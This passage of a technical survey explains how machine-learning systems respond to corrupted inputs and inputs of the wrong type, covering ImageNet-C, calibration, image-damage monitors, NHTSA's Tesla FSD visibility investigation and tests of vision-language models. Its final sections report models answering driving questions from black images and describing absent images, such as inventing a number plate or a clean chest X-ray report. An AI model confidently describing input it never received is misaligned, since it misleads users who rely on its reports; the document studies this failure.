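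The result favours the argument from disagreement, but it is open to serious doubt. The paper describes the degraded data as absent from training, but also states that the team retrained the ensembles with these perturbations. If the networks did learn from degraded data, their disagreement on similar noisy inputs is poor evidence about unfamiliar ones. The paper also plots the distributions without giving a detection rate or an AUROC, so readers cannot work out how many false alarms a threshold would produce.

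In the same experiment, the networks relied almost entirely on the gyroscope and barely used the star-tracker readings. A feature can cause disagreement only if at least some members use it, so a fault confined to the star trackers might cause hardly any disagreement. The paper reports results by severity, not for each fault separately, so it does not show whether this happened.

Anteneh trained an ensemble of ten networks to estimate the gap between a laser's frequency and that of the atom it was driving, using 48 time intervals between the photons that the atom emitted. The ensemble needed 40,000 simulated training examples, 1% of the number in an earlier study that used single networks, and matched that study's accuracy. Anteneh then changed how strongly the laser drove the atom, which had been constant during training. In a separate test, he added random timing errors to the inputs of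 an ensemble trained on clean ones.

In both tests, the epistemic part of the variance responded most to the change. The shifted data here were plainly new to the ensemble, so this is the cleaner of the two results. But the figures are averages over many photon records. They support using an ensemble to notice a faulty detector over a long run of measurements. They don't show that individual scores differ enough to identify a single unsuitable input, which a hospital would need in order to stop one knee film.

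In both experiments, aleatoric uncertainty, the supposedly irreducible part, usually rose too when the inputs changed. Kendall and Gal made the widely cited claim, which Bickford Smith and colleagues quote as misleading, that only epistemic uncertainty increases for inputs unlike the training data. But one would expect aleatoric estimates to change as well if they are themselves the output of a fitted function, because training leaves that function unconstrained away from the data. A monitoring rule that treats a high aleatoric estimate as ordinary noise could therefore miss a real shift in the inputs.

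Both experiments used simulated signals, networks of a single architecture, and disturbances to quantities that the networks depended on, such as the gyroscope's readings or the photon timings. These conditions make disagreement between members more likely. Neither experiment included a new class or an input of the wrong type. All members may have learned to ignore the features that make such an input foreign.

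## Corrupted inputs and how performance degrades

The vibration, frozen star-tracker readings and photon timing errors in those two experiments are all corruptions of the input. Corruption is easier to study than rare diseases or misfiled knee images because researchers can add many kinds of damage to clean data in measured amounts and still know the correct answers.

### Where the damage enters

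A camera image can pick up damage in the environment, in the sensor, in transmission and in software.

Fog, glare, dust and heavy rain change the light before it reaches the camera. The camera is working properly, so a self-test finds no fault. Other corruption arises in the camera, including dirt on the lens, poor focus, blur from vibration and electronic noise in dim light. Software can find dirt by looking for marks that stay in the same place in the image while the scene moves.

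Transmission and storage cause a different kind of damage. JPEG compression divides an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, expresses each block as a sum of 64 patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the amount of each pattern. Strong compression rounds most of the fine patterns to zero, so small details disappear and block edges become visible. A lost data packet may leave part of the picture blank or make the software repeat an old frame.

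Software can also corrupt data that arrived intact. A program may fill in a missing temperature with zero, read Celsius as Fahrenheit, or swap the red and blue channels of a photograph. This damage can be hard to spot because each value may look plausible by itself. (A missing image or an unreadable file is a matter for format checks.)

The effects of the stages add up, though each might be harmless alone. Fog lowers the contrast of a distant car, the sensor adds noise, and compression may then round away the faint difference left between car and road.

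### Lost information and disguised information

A program that reads a Celsius temperature as Fahrenheit gets the wrong value, but the formula F = 1.8C + 32 recovers the right one exactly. If the thermometer fails and the software stores a zero, no formula can recover the temperature.

The same distinction applies to images. Let x be a clean image, y its correct label and x′ the corrupted image. The mutual information I(x; y) is the average number of bits that the image gives about the label. Corruption can't increase it:

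I(x′; y) ≤ I(x; y)

This is the data processing inequality. If the two sides are equal, some function of the corrupted image predicts the label as well as any function of the clean one, and training on corrupted examples might find it. If the left side is smaller, the best achievable logarithmic loss is worse by exactly the difference between the two sides, no matter how much corrupted data the developer collects.

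Fog reduces the contrast in a camera image. In a standard model, the camera records a brightness of I = Jt + A(1 − t), where J is the object's own brightness and A is the brightness of the fog. The factor t = exp(−βd) is the share of the object's light that gets through a distance d of fog with density β. The difference in brightness between a car and the road beside it therefore shrinks to t times its value in clear air.

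If the car and the road differ by 50 grey levels on a clear day and β is 0.03 per metre, the difference falls to 25 levels at 23 metres, 2.5 at 100 metres and 0.25 at 177 metres. Training on foggy images can teach a network to work with a difference of 25 levels, and perhaps 2.5 if the sensor noise is low. At 177 metres, a camera that records brightness in whole levels will usually give the car and the road the same value, so a single image contains almost nothing to learn from.

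In the terms of the previous section, disguised information causes epistemic uncertainty, because more data would reduce it. Lost information causes aleatoric uncertainty, at least for a system with only that camera. Training can still help when information is lost, by teaching a model to use whatever else is in the picture and to give lower probabilities. Adding a radar could supply the lost information, which more training on camera images cannot do.

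### Graded tests: ImageNet-C

The best-known test of corruption is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied 15 types of simulated damage:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
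- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness;
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 types of damage has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. The developer trains a model on ordinary images and then measures its error on all 75 versions. Training on the same 15 types would defeat the test's purpose of estimating how the model handles damage that its developers did not prepare it for.

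The benchmark combines the results into one number. Let E(s, c) be the model's error rate on corruption type c at severity s. The corruption error for that type is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_A(1, c) + … + E_A(5, c)]

where E_A is the error rate of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 types, and lower is better. Some types are much harder than others, and dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest from dominating the average. A score of 100% means that the model does about as badly as AlexNet.

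A model can get a good mCE just by being accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative version to separate clean accuracy from robustness, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. Invented figures for one type of corruption show the difference.

| | Clean error | Error at severities 1 to 5 | Sum | Sum of increases over clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
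| AlexNet | 44% | 60, 66, 74, 81, 89% | 370 | 150 |
| Newer network | 24% | 40, 46, 54, 62, 68% | 270 | 150 |

The newer network's corruption error is 270/370, or 73%, but its relative corruption error is 150/150, or 100%. The 73% reflects its better accuracy on clean inputs rather than a gain in robustness, since corruption raised both networks' error by the same amount. Hendrycks and Dietterich found roughly this pattern in real networks, where relative robustness hardly changed between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNet family.

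Both scores give equal weight to frosted glass and fog, though a car will meet fog far more often. The five levels are settings in a program, so level 3 fog and level 3 blur need not be equally common or harmful. Each test image has only one type of damage, whereas a real camera can have a dirty lens in the rain. The label also stays the same at every level, so a model is marked wrong for misidentifying an object that is no longer recognisable. The scores therefore combine errors where the information was lost with errors where it was only disguised, and a perfect score may be impossible.

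The networks in that study are now old, but newer ones also perform worse as corruption becomes more severe. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied the same style of corruption to COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and tested several more recent object detectors, including three generations of the YOLO family. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds the objects, labels them correctly and places its boxes accurately. Every detector's score fell as severity rose. The size of the fall differed between types of corruption, so an average across types can hide one that a particular system handles badly.

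### Confidence on damaged images

Falling accuracy would be less dangerous if the program's reported confidence fell with it. If a program was right 40% of the time and reported about 40% confidence, users would at least have fair warning.

Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Suppose a classifier reports 90% confidence on clean photographs and gets 90% right. On badly blurred ones, its confidence drops to 65%, but its accuracy drops further, to 40%, so the calibration error rises from zero to at least 25 percentage points.

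In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues ran a large-scale comparison of several ways of estimating uncertainty, using photographs with increasingly severe corruption as well as shifted text and advertising data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the shift grew. Good calibration on ordinary test data also did not reliably predict good calibration on shifted data.

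Temperature scaling, a common way to correct a classifier's confidence, can fail on corrupted images because it is tuned on clean ones. It divides all of the classifier's raw scores by one number T, which the developer chooses so that confidence matches accuracy on clean validation images. With T = 2, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class 51% instead of 67%. That may be right for clean images, but if blur reduces accuracy on images with these scores to 30%, then 51% is far too high. The developer could not have worked out from the clean images how much larger T needed to be. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test data but fell behind other methods as the test data became less like the training data.

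Deep ensembles did best on most of the measures, and about five members were often enough. This is consistent with the idea that averaging lowers confidence when corrupted inputs push the members towards different answers. But the ensembles' calibration got worse too, as one would expect if the members share some of their errors.

All of this applies to models that return an answer for every image. If a system can return nothing for an image, there may be no confidence score to calibrate.

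### Training on simulated damage

The obvious remedy is to add damaged images, with their correct labels, to the training set. This works best when the simulated damage resembles the damage in the images the system will receive.

Random noise changes each pixel independently, which makes fine detail unreliable. A network training on noisy images can reduce its loss by averaging over neighbouring pixels and relying on larger shapes. This should also help somewhat with blur, which removes fine detail, but it does little for fog, which weakens the contrast of large shapes as well. A network that relies on those shapes could even do worse in fog than it did before training on noisy images.

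Training on one severity is limited for the same reason. In light fog the network can learn to amplify faint edges, but when no edges are left in the image, it can only predict from context. If that image is still labelled as containing a car, the loss rewards the network for predicting cars wherever the surroundings suggest one. This may be reasonable for a classifier that outputs probabilities, but if a system has to detect whether a car is actually there, developers have to decide how dense the fog must be before they change the label to "cannot tell".

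Becker and colleagues provide some evidence about real weather, but their results measure the performance of a monitor for damaged images rather than a detector's own accuracy. They trained the monitor with and without simulated weather and tested how well it separated normal driving images from ones taken in bad weather. On one set of real road images, training with simulated weather raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.72 for heavy snow, from 0.77 to 0.82 for dense fog and from 0.79 to 0.87 for heavy rain. The same design reached 0.97 on severe simulated damage.

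The simulation helped in all three kinds of weather, but a large gap remained. Real rain puts drops on the lens, reflections on the road and spray behind lorries, but a simulation may include only the streaks in the air. The real images also differ in content, because people drive differently in snow, so some of the gap might come from the scenes.

Training against corruption can also make corruption harder to notice. Becker and colleagues point out that training tends to make a detector ignore changes in image quality, while a monitor has to respond to them. In their main experiments, they therefore gave the monitor its own branch beside the detector and did not change the detector's training.

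### Detectors that return nothing

A classifier always assigns a class to an image. An object detector returns a list of objects, each with a box, a class and a confidence score, and drops any object whose score is below a threshold. If the threshold is 25% and fog lowers a car's score from 80% to 10%, the car disappears from the list. If the car was the only object, the detector returns an empty list, which is also the correct output for an empty road.

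Corruption can erase information early in the network. For example, a unit that detects edges might output max(0, r − 10), where r is the difference in brightness across the edge. On a clear day, the edge of a car gives an r of 50 and an output of 40. If fog lets through only 15% of the contrast, r falls to 7.5 and the output is zero, the same as for a blank wall. Later layers then can't use this unit to tell the car from a wall. Real networks have many such units with different thresholds, and some will still respond, but fewer do as the fog thickens.

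Becker and colleagues call this failing silently. Most uncertainty measures for detectors are computed from the detections, for instance by averaging the confidence of the three strongest, so there is little to measure when the detections disappear. An ensemble may not help either, because five detectors that all return an empty list show no disagreement.

Their monitor avoids the problem by ignoring the detector's answers and measuring the condition of the image. It works as follows:

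1. A small extra network takes values from several layers of the detector and turns each image into a list of numbers of fixed length, called an embedding.
2. During training, the researchers apply the same sequence of damage, such as blur and then compression, to two different photographs. The loss rewards similar embeddings for that pair and different embeddings for images with different damage.
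3. The average embedding of clean training images serves as a reference point.
4. In use, the monitor scores each new image by the angle between its embedding and the reference. The score is one minus the cosine of that angle, and a score above a threshold raises a warning.

Pairing different photographs that have the same damage makes the embedding depend more on the damage than on the subject. A photograph of a street and one of a kitchen get similar embeddings if both are equally blurred.

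On COCO images with mixed corruptions, the best version of the monitor told damaged images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.89 at the lowest severity and 0.97 at the highest. The best figures from the detectors' own confidence were about 0.53 and 0.78, so at the lowest severity confidence was barely better than chance. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the confidence figures come from different detectors, but the monitor did well on all four detectors that Becker and colleagues attached it to.

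The test favoured the monitor in two ways. The monitor's training included blur, noise and compression, and some of the test damage was of the same kinds, although the exact transformations differed. The monitor also had to judge only whether an image was damaged. Becker and colleagues state that its score does not predict whether the detector will make a mistake. A detector may find every car in a slightly noisy image and miss an unusually shaped car in a clean one.

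For a moving vehicle, the threshold is at least as important as the AUROC. The monitor judges each frame separately, so at 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 18 ordinary frames a minute. A practical system has to combine frames, for example by waiting until most of the last 30 are flagged, and every such rule delays the warning. Becker and colleagues leave video for later work.

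### From one module to the system's output

A detector is usually one part of a larger system. Baidu's Apollo driving software, for example, contains more than 30 learned models and more than 10 conventional components, according to a study that Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) cite in *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*. Some models run in parallel and others take another model's output as input, so a corrupted image can affect the system's final output by several routes.

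The effect of a module's error depends on what the next module does with it. If a detector places a car two metres too far away, the error may make no difference to the planner when the car is 100 metres away, but may cause it to brake too late when the car is ten metres away. If the detector loses a car for two frames, a tracker can fill the gap by assuming that the car kept its speed. After two seconds, that assumption is no longer safe, and the tracker normally stops tracking the car.

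Wang and colleagues tested four open-source systems, for driving, object tracking, speech recognition and dialogue, on inputs with corruptions common to each kind of data. They measured how unfamiliar each module's data was and how uncertain each module was, mainly using Monte Carlo dropout. Across more than 700 experimental configurations, corruption significantly worsened the systems' performance. These measures correlated strongly with errors in the final output for some modules but not for others. When uncertainty rose in one module, it did not always rise in another.

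One explanation is that a module can turn an unfamiliar input into a familiar output. A foggy image may be unlike anything in the detector's training data, but the empty list it passes on is an ordinary input for the planner. A monitor on the planner would then detect nothing wrong, although the error began one step earlier. In other systems, an early module might instead report high uncertainty about something that later modules never use.

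Developers therefore need to test which modules' signals predict errors in their own system. Wang and colleagues also used the signals to reject the inputs that looked riskiest, which improved performance on corrupted data by up to 38%. A typical benefit would be smaller, because that was the largest gain among many combinations and a person or another system must still handle the rejected inputs.

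### The Tesla visibility investigation

The most extensive public case of a suspected failure to detect corrupted inputs concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. It uses only cameras to perceive the road.

Tesla's cars used to have radar as well as cameras, and fog and glare affect radar much less. In mid-2021 the company began switching to cameras alone. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's stated reason, which was that the cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. With the change, Tesla sent its cars a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver.

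The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating that software since October 17, 2024. The investigation initially covered four crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles. In the fatal crash, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to the CarComplaints.com article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The other three crashes involved Model 3 cars.

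On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this stage, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles from model years 2016 to 2026. It lists nine crashes, including one with a death and two with injuries, along with six more recent incidents that may be related.

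NHTSA alleges that the degradation detection system in Tesla's FSD fails to detect poor visibility, fails to warn the driver appropriately, or both. The conditions involved, such as glare and airborne dust, are ones the agency describes as common on the road. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes are consistent with a detector that fails silently, although NHTSA has not published an account of what happened inside the software.

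The allegation covers both the original and updated versions of the system. Tesla began work on the update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 28, 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. It might not have prevented those three, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver has time to act on it.

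There is less evidence about the updated version than about the original. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. Nine crashes among millions of cars also don't show whether FSD is more or less dangerous in fog than an unaided driver. NHTSA is investigating the narrower question of whether the system detects that it can't see and gives the driver enough warning.

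Tesla has claimed that another change, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the loss of performance from glare. The company described it as a breakthrough on an earnings call in April 2025, according to the NHTSA document that closed the first stage of the case. In principle, processing the sensor's raw counts could recover detail that ordinary image processing throws away, but it could not recover detail that a sensor saturated by the sun never recorded. Published test results would help to show which of these applies, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests.

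That request is part of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of July 2 with 24 numbered requests. In other requests, NHTSA asked how many of the training and test examples for the warning software showed fog, glare or dust, where Tesla had set the detection thresholds, and how many true and false alarms resulted. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and then to alert the driver, and which conditions the system can't recognise at all. For each crash, it asked whether the car had the newer software.

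The letter also discloses that Tesla had given investigators an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. According to the letter, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. The letter does not give Tesla's reasons, and NHTSA has asked for them. One possible reason is that drivers were getting too many alerts, since a yellow, silent alert makes false alarms less irritating, although it also makes real ones easier to miss.

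NHTSA also asked Tesla whether some of its public statements match what the system can do. Musk had written that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about it struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla's own account had said it "can drive in whiteout conditions". If drivers believe such statements, they have less reason to watch for fog themselves, which makes a missing alert more dangerous.

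Malay Mail reported that Tesla did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment in March. Tesla's known answers are therefore the ones NHTSA has described, mainly its analysis of the nine crashes and its account of its data problems. Most of its replies to the July letter were due on August 12. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer request 16, which covers what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes also made the system miss more real cases.

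The investigation was apparently still open in mid-October. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it as continuing when reporting that a Tesla had struck a parked patrol car on October 13.

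## Inputs of a type the system was not built to handle

An input of the wrong type can be in perfect condition, such as a sharp, well-exposed knee X-ray sent to a program that reads lung X-rays. Fog, by contrast, degrades an image of the type that driving software was built to read. Training on damaged images would not help the lung program with the knee X-ray, because none of the answers it can give would be correct. The program should reject the image, but many systems have no way to reject an input.

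The mismatch can arise at several levels:

- File format or schema. A program expects a table with a patient's weight in one column and height in the next, and receives them in the opposite order.
- Sensor or modality. Cao and colleagues give the example of an MRI image that reaches a model trained on X-rays.
- Object class. A model that identifies dog breeds receives a photograph of a wolf.
- Language or encoding. A filter for abusive English comments receives one in Finnish. Or the comment is in English, but software decodes it with the wrong character table and turns "café" into "cafÃ©".
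- The question. A user uploads a single chest film and asks whether a nodule has grown since last year. The film is fine and so is the question, but answering it takes two films.

Simple code can handle many format problems, for instance by comparing column names. Telling a wolf from a husky requires a model about as good as the breed classifier. To detect that a single film can't show growth, a system has to determine what the question requires, which a classifier with a fixed task never does.

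### Why a classifier still answers

A closed-set classifier has a fixed list of classes, and the softmax function divides a total probability of 100% among them. Suppose a program sorts chest films into normal, pneumonia and collapsed lung, and a knee film gets raw scores of 1, 4 and 0.5. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 54.60 and 1.65, which add up to 58.97. Pneumonia therefore gets a probability of 54.60/58.97, or about 93%.

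But 93% is the probability of pneumonia only if the film belongs to one of the three classes. A rule that rejects answers below 80% confidence would accept the knee film.

The developer could add a fourth class called "other", but would then need examples to train it on. There is no limit to the kinds of input that are not chest films, so a class trained on X-rays of wrists and skulls might not cover a scanned letter.

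If the three scores double to 2, 8 and 1, the confidence in pneumonia rises to 99.7% because the gaps between the scores are twice as wide. The ranking of the classes is the same, and the evidence is no better.

### Confidence far from the training data

In some networks, doubling every pixel value doubles the scores. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. If such a network has no constant offsets, doubling the input doubles the output of every layer, including the final scores.

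Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this for networks with offsets. The argument goes as follows:

1. Each unit is either on or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row per class and a holds the offsets.
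2. The patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, each with its own V and a.
3. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. A straight line can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it, so αx eventually reaches a region that it never leaves.
4. In that region, the gap between the scores of classes k and j is α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j), where v_k is row k of V. The gap between the top class and every other class grows in proportion to α, and the softmax confidence approaches 100%.

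The theorem requires that no region's V have two identical rows, because the classes those rows represent could then tie however large α became. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, and it holds for almost every direction x.

The theorem applies only in the limit of large α. Confidence can fall as α grows and the input crosses from one region to another, and the theorem can't be used to predict how confident a network will be about any particular strange input. Temperature scaling doesn't avoid the problem, since dividing all the scores by a fixed T only means that α has to be larger to reach the same confidence.

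Pixel values are limited, usually to between 0 and 1 after processing, so the theorem doesn't directly cover images. Hein and colleagues tested images anyway, multiplying random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. After they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, confidence was still above 95% for at least 98.7% of the images across four ordinarily trained networks. These images are bizarre, but they show that limits on pixel values give little protection.

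A format error can produce the same kind of scaling. Suppose an X-ray detector stores grey levels from 0 to 4,095, but the program assumes a maximum of 255 and divides by 255. The brightest pixels then come out at about 16 instead of 1.

Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. A radial basis function network, for example, scores each class by a weighted sum of terms exp(−γd²), where d is the distance from the input to a training example. Far from every example, all the terms are close to zero, so the classes have nearly equal scores and confidence falls toward 1/K for K classes. Like a Gaussian process, though, the network needs a distance measure that suits the data.

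Hein and colleagues also tried to reduce the overconfidence through training. They added noise images to the training set, searched near each one for the variation that made the network most confident, and penalised that confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. On photographs of house numbers it fell from 80% to 26%, but on everyday photographs of other classes it stayed at 76%. The error rate on ordinary test images hardly changed. The method helped least where the foreign images looked most like the training images, so it may help less with a knee film given to a chest film system than with noise.

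### Checks before the model runs

Ordinary code can stop many wrong-type inputs before they reach a model. Engineers describe what a valid input looks like, and the code checks each input against that description.

| Check | What the software tests | Example for a chest X-ray program | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Fields, data types and dimensions | One greyscale image, one patient number, one age | A knee film of the same size |
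| Range | Whether values lie within limits | Pixel values from 0 to 1, age from 18 to 120 | A plausible value in the wrong unit |
| Metadata | Information attached to the file | X-ray, chest, frontal view | A label that someone entered wrongly |

Medical images usually come in the DICOM format, whose header records details such as the scanner type and body part. One field specifies whether low pixel values mean black or white. Reading this field takes almost no effort, but a program that ignores it can receive an image with every grey level reversed and process it without reporting an error.

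Input checks are much more useful on the original file than on the converted one. Software that prepares data for a model often resizes images, turns colour into grey and fills empty fields with a default value, and after that nearly anything satisfies the schema. For example, a colour photograph of a dog becomes a greyscale grid of the right size.

An input can pass a system's checks and still be of a kind the system was not built to handle. Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, describe a heart-ultrasound system made up of several language-model agents. A general triage agent might treat a heart rate of 140 beats per minute as a critical emergency, though it is normal for a newborn. The number has the right type and unit and is within the human range. A stricter check could use a separate range for each age, but it would help here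 only if its designers had thought to include newborns.

A chest film from the wrong patient is even harder to detect. It has the right format, body part and view, and it may be typical of the images the model was trained on. Nothing in the image is unusual, so a detector that scores images for unfamiliarity would accept it too. Finding the error requires information from outside the image, such as the intended patient's earlier films.

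### Which medical images are hard to reject

Because labels can be wrong, a safer system also checks the content of the image. Cao and colleagues tested this on their three groups of images: unrelated ones, incorrectly prepared ones, and ones of a kind missing from the training data.

They ran four evaluations, on frontal chest X-rays, side-view chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, and microscope slides of lymph nodes. For the frontal chest X-rays, they trained a classifier on 10 of the 14 findings in a large public collection. The unrelated images were everyday photographs, symbols, random noise and X-rays of other body parts. The incorrectly prepared group included side views and X-rays of children. The images of unseen conditions were frontal X-rays showing the four remaining findings, which were an enlarged heart, a nodule, a mass, or a collapsed lung.

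Cao and colleagues compared methods that use the image alone, the classifier's scores or internal features, or a separate network trained to reconstruct ordinary images. They tuned each method on some sources and tested it on others, because developers can't collect every foreign image in advance. In the unrelated group for chest films, for example, they drew 3 of 14 sources at random for tuning and used the other 11 for testing. Half of the test images were ordinary and half foreign, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

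Many of the methods did adequately on unrelated and badly prepared images in the chest and retina evaluations, but no method did significantly better than guessing on unseen conditions in either chest evaluation. A film of a collapsed lung differs from an ordinary chest film only by a faint line and an area without lung markings. When Cao and colleagues plotted the reconstruction network's internal features, the films of unseen conditions were mixed in with the ordinary films, while the unrelated and badly prepared images separated easily. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a later collection of medical benchmarks, calls unseen conditions "near" out-of-distribution inputs.

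The best method on average was one of the simplest, a small classifier that learned to separate ordinary from foreign images using the main classifier's internal features. This helps explain how the chest model tested by Wollek and colleagues could accept every non-chest film. A network's internal features may be enough to distinguish a hand from a chest even if its disease scores don't reflect the difference.

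The benchmark is fairly encouraging for the knee film, but much less so for a patient with a disease the program never learned. A hospital that tested its detector only on images of hands and knees would not discover this weakness. The methods date from 2020 or earlier, and Cao and colleagues had no data on unseen conditions for the microscope slides.

### What "wrong type" means for a general-purpose model

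A program built to read chest X-rays has a stated purpose, so a knee X-ray is the wrong type of input for it. Developers offer vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, for knee X-rays, tax forms and holiday photographs. Hodge and colleagues note that the operational design domain (ODD) of a fully autonomous car would cover the whole world, so no input could be outside it. Similarly, almost no image is outside the intended use of a general-purpose model.

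Some limits on input type come from whoever deploys the model. If a hospital uses a general-purpose model to report on chest X-rays, a knee X-ray is the wrong type for that service, though not for the model. The hospital has to state the limit in its instructions or enforce it in code.

The other limit concerns the question and the image as a pair. Each may be normal on its own, but the image may not show what the question asks about. The image may also be missing.

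Unlike the three-class program, a vision-language model is not limited to giving a diagnosis. It can also reply "this is a knee" or "I can't see an image", and whether it declines to diagnose depends on its training and instructions.

Older systems for answering questions about images rarely declined. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, quotes an earlier review that found confident answers even to questions that made no sense for the image. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, then built a test for vision-language models from three kinds of unsolvable multiple-choice question:

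- The right answer is missing. A picture shows a dog, and the options are cat, horse and cow.
- None of the options fits the question. The question asks which animal is in the picture, and the options are colours.
- The question doesn't fit the image. The question asks about a bus, and the picture shows a kitchen.

Most of the models had trouble with these unsolvable questions, including GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model. A model can pass all three tests by refusing every question, so the scoring also has to include solvable ones. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) lists accuracy on solvable questions among the measures for this test.

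### Driving questions with a black image

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, examined whether vision-language models use the camera image when answering questions about driving. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-and-answer pairs on perception, prediction, planning and the car's own behaviour. They tested 12 models on clean images, under 15 kinds of image corruption, and in a condition they call "text-only" or "no image".

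In that last condition, the models received a completely black image. Software can detect a missing image by counting attachments, but a black image has the right format and could come from a covered lens. In either case, the model has no visual information about the scene and should decline to describe it.

The multiple-choice results are percentages of correct answers. Random guessing would score about 33% on the perception questions, which had three options each, and 25% on the behaviour questions, which had four.

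| Model | Perception, clean | Perception, black | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |

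Four of the seven models did about as well in perception with a black image as with a clean one. The behaviour figures are less informative because most models were near chance even with clean images, so their scores could not fall much.

The models could guess from the text. Perception questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the frame, and these details hint at which way a car is probably moving. In the data set that Xie and colleagues started from, "going straight" was the answer to about 79% of the behaviour questions. They rebalanced the answers, but a model may still have learned that most cars go straight.

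Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL 72B scored below chance in perception on black images. They may have often declined to answer, which is the right response but counts as an error, or they may have favoured an option that was usually wrong. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the collapse in their scores doesn't show that they handled the images worse than other models did.

Xie and colleagues also tested questions that stated the fault, for instance that a camera had crashed. GPT-4o's accuracy then fell by about 13 points, and some models replied that they could not determine the answer. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some awareness of damage but seldom mention it unprompted, though the models may simply have relied on what the question said. A separate test gives better evidence because the models had to identify the problem themselves. In that test, GPT-4o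 correctly identified weather problems 57% of the time and sensor faults 44% of the time.

These models are now old, and the question set favoured examples that GPT-4o could interpret. The benchmark still illustrates well that stable scores on bad images can mean a model was not using the images in the first place.

### Describing an image that isn't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", across 20 categories and sent them to models as plain text with no image. They call it a mirage when a model describes the absent image without expressing any doubt. They distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real image or task.

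The models tested were GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. For example, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a chest X-ray and found no acute abnormality.

An instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the mirage rate for nearly all the models, and most then reached 90 to 100%. Developers use such instructions to make models more accurate, but this one also implies that there is an image. Models produced fewer mirages in the companies' chat apps than when accessed directly through code, but this advantage disappeared when the message included a line such as "Number of attachments: 1".

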